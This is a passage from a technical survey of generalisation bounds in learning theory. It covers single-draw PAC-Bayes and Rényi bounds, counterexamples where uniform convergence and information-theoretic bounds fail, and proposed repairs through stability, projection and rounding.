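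Conditioning on the seed works as it does for mutual information. For each fixed seed, the leakage bound applies with that seed's own leakage. The bound therefore also holds for a random seed, and the user can insert the leakage for the seed the run actually used. Revealing the seed never lowers the worst-case leakage.

### One model drawn from a posterior

PAC-Bayes has its own single-draw bounds, which use a prior that the analyst chooses instead of the unknown average output distribution. Olivier Catoni, and separately Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, published the first ones in 2007. Omar Rivasplata and others gave a more general form in 2020. Suppose an algorithm turns the sample S into a posterior Q_S and draws one model W from it. For a loss in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ over both S and W,

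kl(L_S(W)‖L(W)) ≤ ( ln(Q_S(W)/P(W)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof is shorter than the one for the average. Maurer showed that the average of exp(n·kl) is at most 2√n when the model is drawn from the prior. Dividing by the density ratio Q_S/P gives the same limit for a model drawn from the posterior, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound. The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q_S/P) over draws from the posterior, so this bound replaces it with the value of ln(Q_S/P) for the model actually drawn. However, the bound holds only for the posterior that the algorithm produces, not for all posteriors at once.

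Blanchard and Fleuret's version multiplies the log ratio by (n + 1)/n and has ln((n + 1)/δ) as its last term. Catoni's contains a constant that the analyst must fix in advance. At 50,000 examples, a log ratio of 1,000 nats and a training error of 2%, all three limit the expected error to about 6.2% if Catoni's constant is well chosen. Hellström and Durisi print a similar bound without √n inside the logarithm, but their proof applies Markov's inequality for a fixed parameter value and then optimises the parameter separately for each run. Repairing this step puts √n back inside the logarithm.

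Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replace the log ratio with a Rényi divergence of the whole posterior from the prior:

kl(L_S(W)‖L(W)) ≤ ( D_α(Q_S‖P) + ((2α − 1)/(α − 1)) ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ) / n.

Their proof applies Markov's inequality to the draw of W, uses Hölder's inequality to move from Q_S to P, and then applies Markov's inequality again to the sample. The multiple of ln(1/δ) is larger because the proof uses Markov's inequality twice.

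Two normal distributions show what the change costs. Let prior and posterior have the same standard deviation τ on every weight, and let their centres be a distance r apart, with r²/(2τ²) = 1,000. The log ratio for a random draw is then itself normal, with mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2,000, or about 45. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bounds on the gap are as follows:

| Bound | Total in nats | Gap |
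|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, typical draw | 1,009 | 0.100 |
| Density ratio, worst draw in 1,000 | 1,147 | 0.107 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 2,017 | 0.142 |
| Rényi, α = 1.06 | 1,135 | 0.107 |

The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the average is also 0.100, so the bound is practically no looser for a single model in this example. The Rényi bound of order 2 would be better only if the density ratio were more than 22 standard deviations above its mean.

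### Training networks to minimise the bound

In experiments with neural networks, Viallard and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained a network on half of the data, saved its weights after every pass as a candidate prior, and kept the candidate that did best on the other half. Starting from that prior, they trained on the second half to minimise the bound itself, then drew 400 networks from the resulting posterior. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two learning rates and four noise levels. The Rényi bound of order 2 was the tightest on average in 20 of these 24 settings. The table gives some of the bounds on the error rate, in per cent.

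| Data | Learning rate | Noise variance τ² | Density ratio | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 25.4 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 68.8 | 30.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The two columns belong to different networks, because each method minimised its own bound. The log ratio depends on the noise drawn at each training step, and its gradient contains that noise divided by τ². At low noise levels this term is very large and drives the weights away from the prior. In the first row, the log ratio reached about 7,600 nats. The Rényi divergence depends only on the distance between the centres, and training kept it near 2. The experiments therefore show that the Rényi bound is the better training objective, but they don't show that it is the tighter bound. An analyst could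 train with the Rényi bound and then evaluate the density-ratio bound on the trained network.

A divergence of 2 nats also means that the second phase hardly changed the network. It learned almost entirely from the first half of the data, and the second half served mainly as a test set.

Surprisingly, the certificate for a single network was tighter than the certificate for the average, which was 3.3% in the first row. The average over the posterior has no usable formula, so Viallard and colleagues estimated it from the 400 networks, and the allowance for sampling error loosened the certificate more than moving to a single model did. Networks from one posterior had similar test errors. In one of the noisiest settings, on Fashion-MNIST, the test error was 12.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. That spread comes from the noise added to the weights, not from repeated training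 with new seeds.

*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, September 2026) compared the same two bounds on much smaller models. A weighted majority vote combines the predictions of many simple classifiers. Bastian and colleagues learned a distribution over the weights, drew one set of weights from it and certified the resulting vote. The density-ratio bound was consistently tighter, as the theory predicts, but the Rényi bound, with α = 1.5, was faster to optimise. On every dataset, the Rényi method trained faster than the methods that certify an average vote, whereas the density-ratio method was the slowest of all on three datasets. A vote has far fewer parameters than a neural network, which may be why noise in the log ratio was less harmful.

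Certificates for the average vote were still the tightest on all but one dataset, though only by a small margin. Older bounds on a vote's error, which are calculated from the errors of its members, were much looser and became vacuous on one dataset. For problems with more than two classes, Bastian and colleagues trained the member classifiers on one half of the data and the vote on the other, then swapped the halves. The certificate then covers a weighted average of the two votes' error rates, so neither vote has its own guarantee at that level.

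## Where the bounds provably fail, and the repairs

For some learning problems, theorists have proved that a whole family of bounds stays large while the true generalisation gap shrinks towards zero. Other loose bounds may only need a better proof.

### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed such a problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and d noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part x is normal with variance 32/d per coordinate and has nothing to do with the label. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to raise its score, which is y times the classifier's output. The result is

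w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where w₁ multiplies the signal and w₂ the noise. The weights are the same for every batch size and every minibatch order V.

On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score, and the noise adds a normal variable with standard deviation 32·sqrt(n/d). On a training example, the score is about 36, because w₂ contains that example's noise vector, whose squared length adds about 32 to the signal's 4. With n = 50,000 and d = 20 million, the standard deviation is 1.6, so the classifier makes no training errors and mislabels 0.6% of new examples.

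Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the label, gives a mirrored sample S′. Because the noise is symmetric, S′ is exactly as probable as S. But the classifier trained on S gives each mirrored example a score of about 4 − 32 = −28 and mislabels all 50,000.

A uniform-convergence bound has to cover this case. The analyst may exclude a fraction δ of samples and restrict the class to the models that training returns on the rest. These models all have an expected error below 1%. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its mirror image both remain, whichever samples the analyst excludes. The class then contains a model with an expected error of 0.006 and an error of 1 on a sample that was not excluded, so the bound is at least 0.99.

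Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained by SGD to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Moving every training point to the other sphere and swapping its label produces an equally probable sample, and the network misclassified every point in it. The network's test error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the training set grew from 4,000 to 65,000 examples.

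Nagarajan and Kolter also measured two published bounds based on the size of the weights, using a five-layer network trained on n MNIST examples, one at a time. The bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, while the test error fell as n^(−0.43). Ten times as much data therefore multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8 or so and divided the error by about 2.7. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The impossibility result does not cover one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the expected loss exceeds the training loss. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

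### Which bounds inherit the failure

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a noisy predictor. To derandomise it, an analyst centres a posterior Q_w on the trained network w and adds an allowance for the effect of the noise,

|L(w) − L(Q_w)| + |L_S(w) − L_S(Q_w)|.

Another method requires that the noise never changes a prediction by more than a set margin. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that both methods fail on their example.

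The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, so on the mirrored sample it also covers the posterior centred on the classifier trained on S. If the noise hardly changes that classifier's losses, the posterior's error is about 1 on the mirrored sample and 0.006 on new data. Since kl(1‖0.006) is about 5.1, the posterior's divergence from the prior must be at least about 5.1 nats per example. Stronger noise can lower the divergence but raises the allowance. The table compares several bounds for this classifier, whose true gap is 0.006.

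| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over the returned models | at least 0.99 |
| PAC-Bayes with an allowance for noise | at least 0.22 |
| PAC-Bayes with a margin | at least 0.98 |
| Uniform stability | 1 |
| Paired examples, information in the weights | 1.18 |
| Paired examples, information in the 0–1 losses | 0.006 |
| Average stability | 0.006 |

Uniform stability fails because the classifier mislabels an example's mirror image only if it trained on that example. Average stability succeeds because it measures the loss on the replaced example itself, which rarely changes. The weights reveal every training example through w₂, but the 0–1 losses reveal one only when the classifier mislabels the unused member of its pair. The bounds based on average stability and on the losses therefore succeed, but both nearly restate the test error.

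The argument also does not apply to single-draw bounds, because they do not cover a model trained on one sample and tested on another, but these bounds may still be large. A PAC-Bayes bound can be small for the simplified classifier with w₂ = 0, which has few parameters and makes no errors, but this is not the classifier that training returned.

### Threshold functions

A threshold function assigns 0 to every number below some cut-off and 1 to all others. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to learn one with an error below 1/4 in 99% of samples. If an algorithm returns the largest training point labelled 0, its output carries infinite information about the training data when the data are continuous. This does not rule out another algorithm that reveals less.

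Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, ruled this out for learners that are proper and consistent. A proper learner always returns a threshold, and a consistent one makes no training errors whenever some threshold fits the sample. Suppose the inputs come from a set of 2^k ordered points. For every such learner, randomised or not, there is a distribution with labels that match a threshold and

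I(W;S) ≥ c·(ln k)/n²

for some constant c.

For a deterministic learner, the proof considers samples that contain the leftmost point n − 2 times, a point i labelled 0 and a point j labelled 1. The learner must put its cut-off between i and j. These cut-offs form a table with a row for each i and a column for each j. The proof shows by induction that some row or column contains many different cut-offs. It splits the points into a left and a right half, and considers the case where one row has many different cut-offs in the left half and one column has many in the right half. The cell where they cross contains a cut-off in one of the halves. If it is in the left half, it is new to the column; otherwise it is new to the row. Doubling the number of points therefore adds one more cut-off. The distribution then concentrates on the leftmost point, and occasionally produces a sample whose cut-off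 reveals which of about k/2 points the sample contained.

For 64-bit numbers and n = 50,000, the lower bound is on the order of a billionth of a nat. It grows without limit only as the number of possible inputs does. Bassily and colleagues also left open whether a learner could do better by making a few training errors or returning other functions.

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, closed that gap. Their theorem concerns thresholds on the natural numbers and covers every algorithm that turns n examples into a posterior Q_S over classifiers of any kind. For each such algorithm and each number N, there is a distribution, again with labels that match a threshold, for which every prior P has the following property. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

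KL(Q_S‖P) > N or L(Q_S) > 1/4.

If a learner has an error of at most 1/4 on 99% of samples, its divergence from the prior must exceed N on at least 5% of samples, even if the prior depends on the unknown distribution. Choosing the average output distribution as the prior shows that I(W;S) is at least 0.05N. Every accurate threshold learner therefore has unbounded mutual information on some distribution.

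The theorem's hard distribution depends on the algorithm, so no single distribution need be hard for every algorithm. If the input distribution is known, a short list of cut-offs approximates every threshold, and a uniform prior over that list gives a good PAC-Bayes bound. The theorem is very weak for finite sets of inputs. Its lower bound contains the logarithm of the number of points, applied n times. For 64-bit numbers and base-2 logarithms, this iterated logarithm is below 1 by n = 5. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on the number of points perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

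Steinke and Zakynthinou's paired examples repair the problem, and *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) extends the repair to PAC-Bayes and to general classes of finite VC dimension.

### Gradient descent on convex problems

Pairing does not help in stochastic convex optimisation. Here the loss ℓ(w, z) is convex and L-Lipschitz in w for every example z, and w stays in a ball of radius R. Stability arguments prove that gradient descent with enough small steps comes within order LR/√n of the best expected loss in any dimension d. Uniform convergence over the whole ball generally gives only √(d/n), ignoring logarithms.

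In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) asked whether information-theoretic bounds could also prove that gradient descent generalises. In their simpler counterexample, each example is a unit vector along one of 2n² coordinates, chosen uniformly, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩. Full-batch gradient descent starts at zero and takes n² steps of size n^(−1.5). If no two training examples share a coordinate, each coordinate in the training set ends with a weight of 1/√n and all others stay at zero. A training example then has a loss of −1/√n, while a new example almost always has a loss of 0. For n = 50,000, the generalisation gap is therefore about 0.0045.

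The tiny difference between −0.0045 and 0 is enough to identify which member of a pair was in the training sample. The paired information I is therefore almost at its maximum of n ln 2 nats, whether measured from the weights or from the losses. The bound for this kind of problem is LR·sqrt(8I/n), which here is 2.35 for every n, although a loss between −1 and 1 limits the generalisation gap to 2. Measuring the information one pair at a time gives the same figure for the bound.

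### Whether Gaussian noise helps

The proofs for plain SGD add virtual noise to hide the data, but in a second counterexample by Haghifam and colleagues, no amount of Gaussian noise on the final weights gives a useful bound. Each example is a list of d = 1.5·n²·2ⁿ fair bits. The loss is built so that gradient descent moves a weight noticeably only if its bit is 0 in every training example, and the pattern of moved weights identifies the training sample.

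At n = 20, for instance, there are about 629 million weights, and training moves about 600 of them by 0.005 each. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00004 per weight has a total length of about 1, the radius of the ball, which is enough to change the loss substantially. But that standard deviation is 125 times smaller than the movement of each weight that the noise should hide.

Haghifam and colleagues prove that, for all large n, either the paired information is of order n or the noise changes the loss by a constant amount, even if the analyst knows the distribution and picks the best noise level. On the same example, PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior is the average output distribution also fail with constant probability over samples.

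Haghifam and colleagues measure the size of the noise's effect on the training loss and on the expected loss separately. If the two effects could cancel, the bound would be circular under unlimited noise, as in the largest settings of Peng and colleagues' method. The theorem covers only noise of equal strength in every direction and a loss with kinks. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether Gaussian noise also fails for smooth or strongly convex losses.

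### Every accurate learner

Perhaps some other accurate algorithm reveals less than gradient descent. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, answered this for mutual information with a very simple problem, estimating the mean of vectors whose d coordinates are all ±1/√d. The loss is ‖w − z‖², and w lies in the unit ball. Suppose an algorithm with n examples comes within ε < 1/54 of the best expected loss, on average over samples, whatever the distribution. Then for some distribution, up to logarithmic factors and a constant c,

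I(W;S) ≥ Σᵢ I(W;Zᵢ) ≥ c·d/(ε⁵n⁶).

The lower bound grows with the dimension and applies to randomised algorithms. Livni writes that the noise either makes the algorithm diverge or is "too small to delete enough information".

Uniform convergence succeeds on this problem. The gap of any w is 2⟨w, z̄ − E[z]⟩, where z̄ is the sample mean. The largest gap over all w in the ball is on average at most 2/√n in any dimension, which is 0.009 for n = 50,000.

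The general lower bound is weak at realistic sizes. For a learner with ε = 1/√n, it guarantees a vacuous mutual-information bound only when d exceeds about n^4.5, or 10²¹ for n = 50,000. For some algorithms, the mutual-information bound is vacuous at much smaller d. One example is the sample mean plus just enough noise to double its squared error. With d = 10 million and the same n, its output shares about 3.5 million nats of information with the data, and the bound based on the range of the loss is 24, although the loss never exceeds 4.

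Most of that excess comes from using the range of the loss. For a fixed w, ⟨w, z⟩ is a sum of many small independent terms, so the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter 2/√d. Using this value in Xu and Raginsky's theorem lowers the bound from 24 to 0.007, and the result no longer depends on the dimension. This requires knowing that the coordinates are independent.

Livni left the paired version open. A learner can always lower its paired information by ignoring data. If it trains on 224 of its 50,000 examples, the paired information is at most 155 nats, but the learner is only as accurate as one given 224 examples. Livni asked whether any algorithm could do better than this while keeping the best possible accuracy.

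Idan Attias and others gave a largely negative answer in 2024, which Yueksel (2026) summarises in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*. If a learner comes within ε of the best loss with high probability, its paired information must be of order 1/ε² for linear losses, provided its output stays in the ball, and of order 1/ε for strongly convex losses. The smallest sufficient sample sizes have the same orders, so an accurate learner that uses no more data than necessary reveals a constant share of its sample.

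### Replacing the range of the loss

In the counterexample with unit vectors, the bound multiplies the information by the range of the loss, but the losses on used and unused examples differ by only 0.0045. Replacing the range with the root mean square of this difference gives a bound of 1.18/√n, or 0.0053, which is close to the true gap.

*Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023), by Wang and Mao, achieves a similar effect using stability. It replaces the range with a limit on how much the loss changes when one data point is swapped for another. In the example, no loss changes by more than about 0.0045, so the bound shrinks at the right rate. Wang and Mao report that their bounds address the limitations found by Haghifam and colleagues.

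But the information stays at its maximum, so all of the improvement comes from stability. In this example, average stability gives the exact gap without any information theory. The method also needs a bound on the algorithm's stability, which is hard to prove for a neural network. The paper says that the dependence of current information measures on dimension appears to be an intrinsic barrier. Wang and Mao had earlier noted one existing exception to the counterexamples, chained bounds, which add up information at successively finer resolutions.

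### Projection and rounding

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reduce the information itself. They multiply the weights by a random matrix that leaves only a few numbers, round those numbers to get Ŵ, and map the result back to the original space with the same matrix Θ. This auxiliary model ΘŴ exists only in the proof. If its expected gap is at most ε below that of the real model, then

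E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ E[ sqrt(2·Δ²·I/n) ] + ε.

Here I is the paired information in the rounded numbers for fixed pairs and a fixed matrix, and Δ² is the mean squared difference between the auxiliary model's losses on the two members of a pair.

This works in the unit-vector example because the loss is linear, so a suitably scaled random projection leaves the expected gap exactly unchanged, even if it keeps only one number. Rounding that number to 1,000 levels limits the information to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, instead of about 35,000. The mean squared loss difference is about 2, and the rounding error is negligible. For n = 50,000, the bound is 0.024, about five times the true gap, and both shrink at the same rate as n grows.

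Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain bounds of order 1/√n for the problems of Livni and of Attias and others. For a wider class of non-convex problems, whose loss depends on the weights through an inner product with the data, their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). They also mention an earlier bound based on lossy compression that handles a counterexample by Haghifam and colleagues.

They also show that every algorithm has an auxiliary version that does not memorise its data and has a comparable gap on every distribution, and conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. But a comparable gap does not imply comparable accuracy. A model fixed in advance has no gap and may be useless. In the calculation above, the auxiliary model typically has a length in the tens of thousands, although the real model lies in the unit ball. The result of Attias and others concerns accurate learners,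 so the two results are compatible. The repair does not settle whether a learner can be accurate on these problems without memorising.

### Accuracy forces information into the losses

The losses contain less information than the weights, so lower bounds on the information in the weights do not automatically apply to the losses. In October 2026 Yueksel proved a lower bound for the smallest of the usual paired quantities, the information in the difference between the two losses of each pair. The result covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, with or without a suitable regulariser. It assumes that the learner stays in the unit ball, that it is accurate to within ε on every distribution in a family using a sample of about the smallest sufficient size, and that the dimension is at least proportional to n.

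If someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to each loss difference, the largest information over the family is of order

n/(1 + (τ/ε)²).

Without noise it is of order n, and noise as large as ε still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

In Yueksel's simplest example, the learner returns the sample mean of vectors with coordinates ±1/√d. The loss on the unused member of a pair exceeds the loss on the used one by about 1/n, which is 0.00002 for n = 50,000. When the distribution is centred on zero and d = 64n, the other terms in the difference have a standard deviation of only about 0.18/n. The sign of the difference therefore almost always identifies the training example, so it provides nearly the full bit of information about which member was used.

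Bounds that multiply this information by the range of the loss therefore stay above a constant for some distribution in the family, even though every learner's generalisation gap there is at most of order 1/√n. Replacing the range with the root mean square of the loss difference restores the right order on average over the family. But the root mean square already gives a bound of the same order without the information term.

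The theorem gives only orders of magnitude, since the constants in its lower and upper limits are about 0.0004 and 6.9 in the simplest case. It applies only to learners that are accurate across the family of distributions, because a learner that always returns the best model for one distribution reveals nothing about its training examples on that distribution. It does not cover the 0–1 loss, where a difference is either zero or a full error. A classifier therefore cannot reveal its training examples through tiny differences in that loss, which helps explain why the paired bounds follow the measured gap of image classifiers.

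### Limits on tight bounds

Each of these counterexamples applies only to particular kinds of bound. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and others, considers whether any bound can be tight for overparameterised models, which have too many parameters for the data to determine. A bound that ignores the algorithm is not tight for a large fraction of combinations of algorithm and distribution. Even a bound designed for one algorithm cannot be tight for all distributions if that algorithm learns well enough over a range of them.

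Suppose a classifier is trained on a sample that omits nearly all possible inputs. Its error is close to 0 if the true labels of the missing inputs match its predictions, and close to 1 if they are all the opposite. A bound computed only from the sample, the classifier and the algorithm has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be close to both errors.

Tight bounds are still possible for specific pairs of algorithm and distribution. Mutual information can differ between the two cases, but only because it depends on the unknown distribution.

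### Training without minibatches

Many of the finite bounds for gradient methods rely on randomness in training, so it matters whether networks need that randomness to generalise. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and others trained modern image networks on CIFAR-10 using the full training set at every step. With explicit regularisation, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to a strong SGD baseline.

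Random minibatches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this dataset. They may still matter in ordinary training, since the explicit regularisation may replace an effect of minibatch noise in SGD. The experiment also removes only one of the random choices set by the seed, because the initial weights can still be random without minibatches.

If the initial weights are the only randomness, conditioning on them generally makes the information between the training data and the learned weights infinite. The bound is then vacuous, even if the network generalises as well as one trained by SGD. An explanation that covers both networks has to rest on something they share, such as stable predictions or a flat region of the loss, and only SGD has a random minibatch order.
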